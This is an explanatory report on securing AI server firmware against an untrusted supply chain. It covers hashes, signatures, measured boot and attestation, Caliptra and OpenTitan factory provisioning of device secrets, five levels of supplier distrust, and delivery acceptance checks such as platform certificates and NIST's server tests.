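# Secure firmware provisioning and measured boot for AI hardware with an untrusted supply chain

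## Firmware, boot and the suppliers of an AI server

Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device and controls its hardware, below the operating system. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and almost every electronic device has some, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from NIST, the US standards agency. An AI server, which trains or runs AI models, has a lot of firmware on many chips from many companies, and the server's owner has usually written none of it.

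Secure firmware provisioning puts the right code, keys and settings into an AI server and keeps the wrong ones out. Measured boot records the code that the server runs as it starts. Together, they let a server give evidence of its state to someone who did not see it built. But this evidence comes from chips made by the server's own suppliers, so an owner needs to know which suppliers each technique still requires them to trust.

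Attackers like firmware because it runs below the operating system. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains that a threat there can persist and evade ordinary security measures. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes a demonstration by Nvidia and the security company Eclypsium in which compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without the usual tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result. But very small changes at this level can do a lot of damage. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). That was a memory fault unrelated to firmware, but malicious firmware with access to the same memory would also need to change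 only one bit.

### The parts that run firmware

Maintenance guides show roughly how many parts of an AI server have their own firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 components for one current server. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers a slightly older model, identifies more of the outside suppliers.

| Part | What it does | Suppliers named in the two guides |
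|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (here GPUs) | Do the arithmetic of the AI model | Nvidia |
| CPU boot firmware | Starts the main processor and hands over to the operating system | Nvidia issues it |
| Management controllers | Monitor, restart and update the server | Nvidia issues their firmware |
| Network cards | Connect the server to other machines | Nvidia, Intel |
| Switches and signal repeaters | Carry data between chips inside the server | Nvidia, Broadcom, Astera Labs |
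| Storage drives | Hold data and software | Micron, SK Hynix, Samsung, Kioxia |
| Power supplies | Convert and regulate power | Delta, LiteOn |
| Small programmable logic chips | Handle control tasks on the circuit boards | None named |
| Security chips | Check firmware, or store and sign records of it | Nvidia for some, none named for others |

A rack also has firmware outside its servers. NVIDIA's guide for GB200 racks lists separate firmware files for the switch trays and the power shelves.

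A single row of the table can cover several processors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that AI chips often carry small reprogrammable processors of proprietary design on the main piece of silicon, probably for chip management, security and data handling. *FAARM* (2025) examines such a controller in Arm's Mali GPUs. The host computer typically loads the controller's firmware without checking its integrity, so malicious firmware could leak protected data or silently alter an AI model's output. Mali GPUs are mostly found in phones, and firmware on data-centre chips may be checked, but malicious firmware would have the same consequences there.

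The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer in a server, used to monitor, restart and update the server remotely. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains that it has its own firmware, operating system and network address. An administrator, or an intruder who gains access, can use it to install new firmware on other parts over the network. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new BMC flaws across several large server makers. Scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet.

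### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns a firmware file containing only the word "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba. If the file contains "Hello" instead, the number begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

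A digital signature ties a hash to whoever approved it. The vendor, which sells the chip and signs its firmware, holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the hash beginning 2cf24dba. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. A valid signature shows that the vendor approved this exact file, but not that the file is free of flaws.

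The checking software still has to establish whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party or device, and certificates form a chain when the key in each one signs the next. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces Nvidia's chain through five links, from a certificate in the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate. The root certificate is self-signed, so no higher authority confirms it. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the checking software ignores the copy that arrives with the others and uses one it already holds.

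### Blocking code and recording it

In secure boot, each stage of start-up runs the next only if it carries a valid signature. The machine needs a list of accepted signers, which usually comes preinstalled. In server CPUs that follow UEFI, the common standard for boot firmware, the system and operating-system vendors install the certificates and hashes, according to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). For example, a recent update gave the B200 a new Microsoft key, signed by Nvidia's platform key. Unless the owner changes the settings, the approved code on that machine is whatever Nvidia or Microsoft has directly or indirectly approved.

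Measured boot is a start-up in which each stage records a hash of the next before running it. Such a hash, taken of code or configuration before its use, is a measurement. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the internet standards body IETF, give an example with three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that finds and starts the operating system, and then runs it. The bootloader measures the core of the operating system and runs that. The bootloader must have no way to change what the earlier stage recorded about it, or bad code could tidy up its own record. (How a chip combines these hashes is a matter of simple arithmetic, but it needs some care.)

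Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first. It belongs to the root of trust, a small part of the chip that usually consists of fixed logic and read-only code. The rest of the system depends on the assumption that the root of trust behaves correctly.

Secure boot accepts any code with a valid signature, including old code with known flaws. NIST's *CVE-2026-8863 Detail* describes several small Microsoft-signed bootloaders that an attacker with administrative rights could use to run arbitrary code before the operating system loads. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists loaders from Oracle Linux and openSUSE among the affected programs. They stay usable on a machine until somebody updates its list of forbidden code. Rollback exploits the same weakness by reinstalling an older, validly signed firmware version with a known flaw. Secure boot also gives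 a remote owner little evidence of whether it is on, since a server starts up without it too.

With measured boot, the record would include the old bootloader's hash, and the owner could reject the machine. But measured boot alone doesn't stop malicious code from running, and that code could read or wipe a drive before anyone checked the record. An owner who wants to keep bad code out and also know what ran needs both secure boot and measured boot.

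Some attacks get past both. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) carries an October 2026 report by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica on a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that virtually all suppliers of UEFI firmware use. An attacker can exploit the flaw to run code before defences such as secure boot take effect. *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the flaw is 18 years old and affects servers that start over a network. A measurement would not directly reveal such an attack, because the hash is taken before the firmware runs and the attacker corrupts the firmware's memory afterwards. The measurement would still identify the firmware version, so the owner could find the machines that need the repair.

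### Who reports and who judges

A record of the boot is useful to an outsider only if the machine's software could not have forged it. Attestation is a device's signed report of its identity and measurements. The verifier is the party or program that checks the report and decides whether to accept the device. It needs someone to supply reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware should produce. In the toy example, the device reports 2cf24dba, and the verifier finds that this matches the value that the supplier of reference values has listed for the approved file. Real reports need more checks, for instance that the report is not a replay of last month's.

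*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) allows a manufacturer, a distributor or the device's owner to supply the reference values. In practice, the supplier is typically the manufacturer, which also typically vouches for the part that nothing measures and for the key that signs the report. The verifier then compares a statement from the manufacturer's chip with a list from the manufacturer. This works well for detecting tampering by someone in a warehouse, but it can't detect tampering by the manufacturer.

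*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, argues that a matching hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit of the code, and that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs reports that nobody reads. Google acts on the results by having its scheduler give jobs and user data only to machines that pass attestation. Its paper *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes this process and explains that one machine may contain several roots of trust, each covering a different part.

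### From design to data centre

NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) lists the general risks of a hardware supply chain: counterfeiting, unauthorised production, tampering, theft, and the insertion of unexpected hardware or software. An attacker's place in the chain determines which of these they could do.

The supply chain starts with the designer, for example Nvidia, which describes the circuits in code, writes the read-only start-up program and later writes and signs the firmware. The designer has more power than any later party. It could hide a backdoor in the circuits, or sign a malicious update years after the sale, and the update would pass every signature check. It also knows any secret that all chips of the model share.

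The design then goes to a foundry, such as TSMC, which makes the silicon. The foundry could alter the circuits, or make extra chips and sell them. It must have the full physical layout to make the chip, so it could also copy the design or extract a key that the designer wired into every chip. It does not automatically learn values that someone else writes into the chip later.

A company other than the foundry often tests and packages the chip, and may also write its fuses, the one-time programmable memory that holds keys, settings and version counters. Each chip needs its own secret, which a dishonest test firm could copy as it is written. The firm could also write a secret it already knows or leave a debugging port open. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, lists forged secrets from a malicious manufacturer as a threat and scrambles the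 fused value with a key built into the chip design. This helps against a test firm acting alone. The protection is weaker if the foundry is also untrusted, because a foundry that had extracted the design key could undo the scrambling if it also had the fused values. The specification does not cover foundry integration, post-manufacture testing or the security of factory operations.

Next, an assembler mounts the accelerator on a board and builds the board into a server with a BMC, drives, network cards and power supplies. It loads firmware onto many of these parts. It cannot forge the chip vendor's signature, but it can choose an old signed version, add a component or keep a BMC password. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled physical attacker can also evade detection by a separate security chip on the board by placing a device on the wires to a memory chip. The assembler can stay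 involved after the sale. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* concerns updates in which Dell's management controller installs firmware on an Nvidia GPU board, and Cisco supplies an upgrade script that works through the management side of its AI server.

The last suppliers are the carriers and resellers. They can open the crate, swap a part for a counterfeit, rewrite an unprotected memory chip or steal the machine, and they learn where it is going. They normally have neither the signing keys nor the factory's secrets, so they are the easiest suppliers to guard against with cryptography, provided that someone checks the delivery.

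### Five levels of distrust

Tracing the journey backwards gives five cumulative levels of distrust, so an owner at level 3 also distrusts everyone at levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Newly distrusted | Suppliers still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carriers and resellers | Assembler, test and packaging firm, foundry, designer |
| 2 | Server assemblers | Test and packaging firm, foundry, designer |
| 3 | Chip test and packaging firms | Foundry, designer |
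| 4 | The foundry | Designer |
| 5 | The chip designer and firmware signer | None |

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. The levels describe trust, so distrusting a foundry in this sense is not an accusation against it. They also concern only bad intent, and honest mistakes such as the EDK II flaw can occur at any level.

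The step from level 4 to level 5 is the largest. At level 4, the owner must establish that the chip matches its design. At level 5, the owner must also establish that the design has no backdoors and that the designer does not abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Few commercial buyers go this far, but two rival states that want to check each other's AI development may have to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that, for both states to trust a data centre, they would need confidence in every actor in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. According to the paper, it is unclear what would give them that confidence.

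Real companies do not match the table exactly. Nvidia designs accelerators and also sells complete servers, so a buyer who distrusts Nvidia as an assembler has little reason to stop at level 2. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes the protection customers get when the vendor and operator are separate and would need to collude. The other chips in the server have their own supply chains, so an owner may work at level 1 for the accelerator and level 5 for a network card.

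Suppose an accelerator reports 2cf24dba, with a valid signature and an unbroken chain of certificates. The verifier would receive the same bytes at all five levels, but how much they prove depends on the level. At level 1, they are good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved file. At level 2, they are still good evidence about that chip, but the assembler may have tampered with the parts around it. At level 3, the test firm may have kept a copy of the chip's secret, so the report could have come from another computer, such as a laptop. At level 4, the chip may contain a circuit that no hash covers. At level 5, the designer may have built the chip to report 2cf24dba whatever it runs.

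## Giving a chip its secret and certificate in the factory

A chip needs a private key to sign attestation reports, and a verifier needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The factory provides both. It writes a random value, the unique device secret (UDS), into the chip's fuses. The chip computes a key pair from the UDS, and the vendor signs a certificate for the public key. This certified key pair is the chip's factory identity, which the standards call the IDevID. Anyone else who obtains the UDS can compute the same private key and forge the chip's reports.

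### Caliptra and the chips that contain it

The open-source root of trust Caliptra can go into CPUs, GPUs, network cards and other kinds of chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it together and announced it at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, according to Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. The four companies make up its technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote. The circuit descriptions and firmware are public, and CHIPS Alliance lets anyone build them into a chip.

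Kelly (2025), presenting the design for Microsoft, lists its main parts: a processor, read-only memory, fuses, a random number generator, cryptographic engines and a key vault. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the design as covering identity and measurement, and version 2.1 as a complete security subsystem. Version 2.1 includes controllers for the fuses and for the chip's stages of manufacture, so it covers much more of what happens in the factory.

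It is harder to establish which AI chips contain Caliptra. Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* (2024) forecast that the first chips with it would reach the market in 2026. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, offers version 1.0 as an option. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, a news summary, describes a root of trust that includes Caliptra 2.0 as standard in Microsoft's 2025 cloud fleet. That would be earlier than the forecast, and a summary is weak evidence. None of this shows that any particular AI accelerator now on sale contains Caliptra.

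Nvidia's role in the Caliptra project doesn't show that its own products contain Caliptra. For the switches in GB200 racks, Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* places the identity keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a standard security chip called a TPM, depending on the part. Nvidia's own certificate authority certifies all of these keys. An owner who wants to know whether an accelerator contains Caliptra, and which version, has to ask the vendor.

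OpenTitan, a related open design, has more public evidence of use. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that chips containing OpenTitan are shipping and that engineers are adapting parts of the design for Caliptra. The OpenTitan project also lists an October 2025 post by the chip company Rivos about provisioning an OpenTitan block inside a larger chip.

### From raw chip to production

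CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a provisioning sequence for version 2.1, which vendors may change. A new chip starts in a state called Raw, in which every fuse reads zero and almost nothing works. A tester, a machine with an electrical connection to the chip, sends a password that moves the chip into its first test state. The tester checks the circuits, then writes lifecycle tokens, which are passwords for later state changes, and the hash of a debugging password into the fuses. After more tests, it uses a token to move the chip into the manufacturing state.

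Most of the chip's permanent settings are written at this point. The tester burns hashes of the public keys used to verify the chip's firmware into fuses, and starts the procedure that creates the unique device secret (UDS). It then collects a certificate request from the chip and forwards it to the vendor's signing hardware, which returns a certificate. Finally, the tester moves the chip into a production state.

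*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes the state as a counter in the fuses that can only increase, so the chip cannot return to an earlier state. The fuse controller can also lock sections of the fuses against further writing, and it locks the one that holds the UDS. The password for leaving the Raw state has weaker protection because it is a constant in the circuit design and the same in every chip. A foundry could read it from the layout but would gain little, because a raw chip has no secrets yet.

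Each state also determines who can look inside the chip. An engineer can use a debug port to stop a processor and read its memory, and a tester can use test circuits to read and set storage cells across the whole chip, so either route could expose a secret. One small port always stays open, but it only shows and changes the state.

| State | Use | Debug and test access, besides the lifecycle port |
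|---|---|---|
| Raw | Chip fresh from the foundry | None |
| Test unlocked | Testing circuits, fusing tokens | Both Caliptra processors and all test circuits |
| Test locked | Moving chips between test sites | None |
| Manufacturing | Fusing the UDS and key hashes, requesting the certificate | None, except a chip-level port if the vendor enables it |
| Manufacturing, debug unlocked | Finding faults before shipment | Both processors, and test circuits outside Caliptra if the vendor enables them |
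| Production | Normal use | None |
| Production, debug unlocked | Finding faults after shipment | Same as for manufacturing, debug unlocked |
| Return | Analysing a chip sent back to the vendor | Both processors and all test circuits |
| Scrap | Permanent retirement | None |

The guide contradicts itself about debug access in the manufacturing state, when the factory programs the unique device secret (UDS) into the chip. Its text describes debug access as open again, but its table shows the processors' debug ports closed. Like the table, the main CHIPS Alliance specification locks debugging of Caliptra's processor in this state. The vendor still controls the chip-level port, so an owner who distrusts the test firm should ask whether that port was open.

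Debugging can resume later with authorisation. In the manufacturing state, the tester must supply a 256-bit password that matches the fused hash. In production, the chip issues a random number, and the vendor must sign it together with the chip's identifier, so the vendor keeps debug access to chips it has already sold. There can be up to eight access levels, each with its own keys.

Caliptra limits what the vendor can do with that access. Before the debug port opens, the chip clears its key vault and switches from the real UDS to a publicly known value, so nobody can use the port to sign as the original chip. The chip also records its state in a certificate that it issues during start-up, which lets a verifier reject a chip that the factory never locked. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* is stricter and rules out any debug unlock in production, on the grounds that an outsider could hijack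 the device without its processor detecting it. The vendor can still reopen a returned OpenTitan chip with a token unique to that chip, but the hardware first erases the owner's data, and the chip can never go back into service.

### Three ways to create the secret

In Caliptra 2.1, the chip can create its own UDS, so the test firm never needs to handle the secret. The read-only code confirms that the chip is in the manufacturing state, takes 512 bits from the random number generator and writes them to the fuses in pieces of 32 or 64 bits. CHIPS Alliance gives the length as 384 bits in one passage, but the fuse map reserves 512. At each cold start, a circuit unscrambles the fused value to produce the actual UDS.

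This method relies heavily on the generator. A dishonest designer could build one that encrypts a counter with a key that only the designer knows. The first chip would get the encryption of 1, the next the encryption of 2, and so on. The numbers would look random to everyone else, but the designer could recompute all of them. A foundry could do the same by altering the circuit.

The chip tests its generator only for faults. By default, CHIPS Alliance has the chip report a failure if a generator wire repeats the same bit 41 times in a row, or if the share of ones is too high or too low. An encrypted counter would pass these tests because its output has no visible pattern. The thresholds come from settings outside Caliptra, so someone who controlled those settings in the factory could loosen them and let a faulty generator pass.

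The generator could also be rigged more crudely, so that it produces only 2³² different values, about 4.3 billion. An attacker could then compute the public key for each value and compare it with the one in the chip's certificate. At a million values per second, the search would take at most 72 minutes. The attacker would also need the unscrambling key, which the designer has and the foundry could extract. Nobody else would find the flaw by looking at one chip's UDS, even if they could read it, because a working generator is equally likely to produce any 512-bit number.

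With external injection, factory equipment generates the random value and sends it to the chip's fuses, so the chip's own generator isn't used. Caliptra 1.0 works this way, as do chips that use only the Caliptra 2.1 core without the rest of the subsystem. An auditor can examine one certified machine more easily than a generator inside every chip. But whoever controls that machine, or its connection to the chip, can record or choose the values. This is a poor tradeoff for an owner at distrust level 3, who does not trust the test and packaging firms, unless the vendor runs the equipment and encrypts the value all the way to the chip.

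The remaining method combines the generator's output with a value from the factory. If the combination is sound, a cheat has to know both inputs, so a designer with a rigged generator would need help from the factory, and a test firm that kept a copy of its own value would need a rigged generator. The order in which the two numbers are chosen matters. If the chip XORs them, a test firm that sees the chip's number first can choose its own to produce any result it likes. Hashing the two together would prevent it from choosing the whole result. Neither method protects against a designer whose read-only code secretly ignores the factory's value, or against anyone who can read the finished fuses.

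Mixing is the best of the three methods for an owner who doubts both the designer and the factory. Generating the secret on the chip is nearly as good if the owner doubts only the factory. The certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance specifies don't record which method the factory used, so the owner has to rely on the vendor's word or an audit of the factory.

### Requesting the certificate

The chip derives its factory key pair from the UDS and then clears the UDS from the key vault. Caliptra's read-only code can sign with the private key, but no software can read the key. At the tester's request, this code produces a certificate signing request, a message containing the public key and a signature made with the matching private key. Version 2.1 produces two of these messages, one for a conventional elliptic-curve key and one for an ML-DSA key, a newer type designed to resist quantum computers.

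The tester forwards the requests to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that holds the vendor's signing key and signs a certificate for each request. The signature takes up 96 bytes in the elliptic-curve certificate and 4,627 bytes in the ML-DSA one. CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping the certificates in the larger chip's ordinary permanent storage or in an accessible service. This is safe because they contain nothing secret. To save space, the vendor can store only the signature and have the firmware rebuild the rest of the certificate from a template.

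### Cloned chips, leaked secrets and forged requests

In the Caliptra specification's threat analysis, CHIPS Alliance starts with four properties of an ideal factory identity: nobody but Caliptra can alter it during manufacture, nothing but a Caliptra chip can impersonate it, nobody can clone it to another chip of the same kind, and nobody can extract its private key. It then tells vendors to examine the threats from the equipment that injects the UDS, the equipment between the chip and the HSM, and physical attackers.

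If the factory injects the UDS, dishonest equipment could clone a chip by fusing the same value into two chips of one model. Both chips have the same unscrambling key, so they would compute the same UDS and the same private key. The attacker would not need to know any of these keys. One chip could go into the owner's server with malicious firmware, while the other ran approved firmware in the attacker's laboratory. If the attacker could redirect the verifier's requests to the laboratory, the chip there would return the correct responses. The HSM might refuse to certify the same public key twice, but this wouldn't help, because both chips could use the same certificate.

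A leaked secret gives the attacker more flexibility because they no longer need a second chip. The test firm would still need the unscrambling key, but all chips of the same model share that key, so one leak from the designer or the foundry exposes every chip whose fused value the firm has recorded. Someone could also try to read the fuses from a finished chip. CHIPS Alliance recommends shielding the fuses, but its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, so Caliptra's security guarantees don't cover such attacks by a well-equipped laboratory.

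An attacker can forge a certificate request without any secret from the chip. The signature on a request shows that the sender holds the private key, but not that the sender is a chip. If a computer at the test firm relays messages to the HSM, it could create its own key pair and submit a request for that key in place of the chip's. The signature would be valid, and the vendor would certify the computer's key as belonging to a genuine accelerator. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 alone leaves this attack open. A vendor might catch it by comparing the number of certificates with the number of good chips, but a firm that secretly scrapped one chip could make the totals match.

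Version 2 adds a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute. The chip computes a 64-byte MAC over the package that contains both requests, and the HSM checks it before signing anything. The laptop's request now fails because the laptop does not have the MAC key.

The protection then depends on who has that key. CHIPS Alliance describes it as a vendor secret held in the chip's key vault. If all chips of a model share it, a single leak would let an attacker forge requests for the whole model. If each chip has its own, somebody must have installed it earlier without the test firm seeing it. The MAC also does not show that the UDS is still secret. If someone had copied a genuine chip's UDS, the chip would still send a valid request, and the HSM would accept it.

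### OpenTitan and the outsourced test factory

OpenTitan's engineers designed their scheme for factories that they do not trust with secrets. *Device Provisioning* gives only the chip and a server with an HSM on the factory floor access to them. The chip can generate its own secrets, as in Caliptra, or the server can inject them. The server encrypts the secrets it injects so that only the chip can decrypt them, which means the test firm's equipment passes on data it cannot read. The hardware also prevents the most important secrets from being injected while test access is open.

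OpenTitan authenticates the certificate request using a secret installed earlier in manufacture. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes how a tester obtains a 256-bit secret from the server and installs it while the chips are still on the silicon wafer. After packaging, the chip signs its certificate data with a key derived from that secret, and the server checks the signature before issuing a certificate. A packaging firm that substitutes its own key will fail this check because it was not present when the secret was installed.

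But the company that tests the wafers handles the secret on its way to the chip. If it gives a copy to the packaging firm, that firm can forge requests. OpenTitan explicitly assumes that the foundry does not collude with the test and packaging firm, though it considers some mitigations. The scheme is useful at level 3, where the owner still trusts the foundry. It is less useful if one company does both the wafer tests and the packaging, or at level 4, where the owner distrusts the foundry too.

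Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), from Intel, describe a simpler procedure for outsourced factories. The chip's key can be generated randomly on the chip, supplied from outside, or derived from tiny physical differences between chips, in which case the chip doesn't need to store it. The test firm reads the public key from each chip and lists it in a signed file with the chip's identifier. A separate facility turns the list into certificate requests, obtains certificates from an offline certificate authority and sends them back for the factory to fuse into the chips.

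The certificate facility handles no manufacturing secrets, and certificates can safely pass through a third party. The exception is when the factory uses keys made elsewhere, because whoever made them could have kept copies. The more serious weakness comes earlier, when the list of public keys is written and signed. The signature protects the list during transfer, but if the test firm controls the equipment that writes and signs it, the firm can list a public key of its own. Intel's procedure would then have the same gap as Caliptra 1.0. A MAC computed inside the chip, or a secret from an earlier stage as in OpenTitan, would close this gap.

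### An identity that the vendor cannot replace

A vendor can't fix a leaked UDS with an update, as it can with bad firmware. The fuses are permanent and the factory has locked them, so the chip will compute the same private key at every cold start. A new certificate for that key wouldn't help, because the thief would still have the key. Caliptra can erase the fused value when a chip retires, but it can't write a new one. The certificate format reflects the key's permanence, with an expiry date of 31 December 9999.

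The vendor can still revoke the certificate, and CHIPS Alliance recommends an online service where verifiers can check for this. But somebody first has to discover the theft, and a stolen key produces valid signatures, while the test firm may keep its copies for years without using them. Revocation also leaves the owner with a chip that can no longer prove its identity through the vendor's certificate. If a test firm turned out to have copied the secrets of a whole batch, the owner might have to replace thousands of accelerators.

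At level 3, a valid factory certificate is good evidence only if the UDS came from the chip's own generator or from a mixture, and the test firm could not read it afterwards. The certificate request must also have carried a MAC or equivalent, under a key that the firm did not have. Caliptra 2.1 makes all of this possible, but the owner cannot confirm from the certificate that the factory did it. Version 1.0 creates the secret outside Caliptra and does not authenticate the request, so the vendor has to supply both protections by other means.

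Some large buyers can avoid part of the problem by doing some of the work themselves. Trippel and colleagues at Google and Microsoft describe three arrangements. A company that designs its own chips can provide the UDS and run the signing system itself. A company that orders chips from a vendor can let the vendor create the UDS, then sign the certificates itself when the chips arrive. It then no longer depends on the vendor's signing key, but the vendor's factory could still have copied the UDS. Most buyers of AI servers buy on the open market, where the vendor both creates the UDS and signs the certificates.

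CHIPS Alliance accepts this limit and aims to make owners less dependent on the factory identity. Caliptra lets an owner add random bits after delivery to create a new key that a thief with only the UDS cannot compute. CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced an October 2026 talk by Google and AMD on a common way for data-centre operators to install their own identity certificates, and one by Microsoft on refreshing a chip's identity from secrets inside it. If a chip's UDS had leaked, a refresh would help only if it used a secret the thief did not have.

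## Accepting a delivery and adding the owner's own secret

Delivery is usually the owner's first chance to examine a machine. By then a carrier may have altered it, and the firm that tested its chips may have kept copies of their secrets. The owner can look for alterations, and can make stolen factory secrets much less useful by adding a new secret to each chip. A careful acceptance procedure has six steps:

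1. Check the seals and custody records before anyone opens the crate.
2. Open the servers, or a sample of them, and inspect the boards.
3. Compare the parts with a component list that the manufacturer signed.
4. Request a first attestation report from each chip that can produce one.
5. Add random bits to each chip's fuses, which gives the chip a new key.
6. Register the new public key and check all later reports against it.

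### Seals, custody records and interception

The US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the best-documented tampering with equipment in transit. Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) reproduces a June 2010 internal NSA document that describes how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to targets abroad. They took the shipments to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implant made contact only after several months.

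A numbered seal helps if the manufacturer sends the number separately, so that the receiving staff can compare the two. A custody record lists who held the crate and when, and an unexplained gap of two days is a good reason to inspect the crate more closely. But people who can repackage a router convincingly can probably also copy a seal, so an intact seal is much less informative than a broken one. A dishonest carrier can also write a false record.

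Another defence is to hide the destination, so that an interceptor can't easily tell which crate to open. In 2015, a Cisco executive said the company was shipping some equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses. Hiding the destination doesn't protect against someone who alters every machine at the factory.

### Inspecting the boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips supposedly gave attackers access through the baseboard management controller (BMC). The article relied on 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

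Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its older and current boards and found no malicious hardware. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, but Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

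In December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack is technically possible with a proof of concept that changed a Supermicro BMC's firmware as the BMC read it from a memory chip. This doesn't show that anyone did it to customers' boards. Several independent laboratories could have confirmed that such implants existed by examining a single altered board, but finding only clean boards can't rule implants out, because the altered ones may be elsewhere.

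An owner who inspects a sample has the same problem. Suppose a delivery consists of 125 servers and the owner opens ten at random. If an attacker altered one server, the owner has an 8% chance of opening it. If the attacker altered ten, the owner has about a 58% chance of opening at least one of them. Even after opening an altered server, the owner has to recognise an unfamiliar part the size of a grain of rice among thousands of legitimate ones.

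Inspection is more reliable when the boards are compared with a reference that the attacker didn't control. In the alleged Supermicro attack, the factories were the suspects, so an inspector would have used the company's design files rather than photographs from the factory. Visual inspection can't reveal an alteration inside a chip's package, so finding one calls for X-raying or opening the chip.

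### Signed component lists

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) publishes a standard format for platform certificates, which are signed lists of a machine's components. TCG (2026) describes a platform certificate as an assertion that a particular machine contains one or more unique roots of trust and a specific set of parts. The entry for a part can include its manufacturer, model and serial number and, for a network card, its network address. The root of trust is often a TPM, whose key ties the list to one machine.

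NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends an automated test on every delivery. The test checks that secure boot is on, that the TPM is active, and that the platform certificate has a valid signature and matches the machine's parts. The buyer should run it on an isolated network. If a machine fails, the buyer should return it as defective. The purchase contract should require the certificate, since some manufacturers offer it only as an option.

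Resellers often add memory or drives, which would make a legitimate machine fail the delivery check. NSA therefore wants contracts to require each reseller to provide a signed record of such changes, called a delta certificate. This creates a weakness at distrust level 1, since a dishonest reseller could fit a counterfeit drive and certify it as an upgrade. The owner can avoid this by buying machines in their factory configuration, or by accepting delta certificates only from firms it trusts.

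### NIST's test on commercial machines

NIST tested component lists first on laptops and then on servers. The servers were a Dell PowerEdge R650, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) ProLiant DL360 and a machine built on an Intel server board. Seagate contributed three 18-terabyte hard drives. NIST's staff acted as customers who had received the machines through a channel they could not verify.

Dell and HPE stored their signed lists on the servers themselves, and their tools could check them offline. Intel kept its lists on a website, where customers looked them up by serial number. Staff booted most of the machines over a network from a separate operating system, so they did not have to rely on the one already installed.

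Dell's server tool shows how the comparison works:

- It checks the signature on the list and follows the chain of certificates to Dell's root certificate.
- It sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. A list copied from another server fails at this point.
- It takes an inventory of the server and compares it with the list. It also compares the identities of the BMC and the TPM.
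- It reports any listed part that is missing or different, and writes a detailed log.

After a machine passed, staff scanned its firmware for unexpected or outdated versions and entered the machine in an inventory for later monitoring.

NIST demonstrated this process on equipment from each manufacturer and also ran tests that were supposed to fail. Staff gave Intel's tool the component list for a different machine, and later the wrong platform certificate, and the tool rejected both. They also changed the hardware of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the monitoring system detected the change. When they removed the cover of an HP laptop, it locked itself until an administrator intervened.

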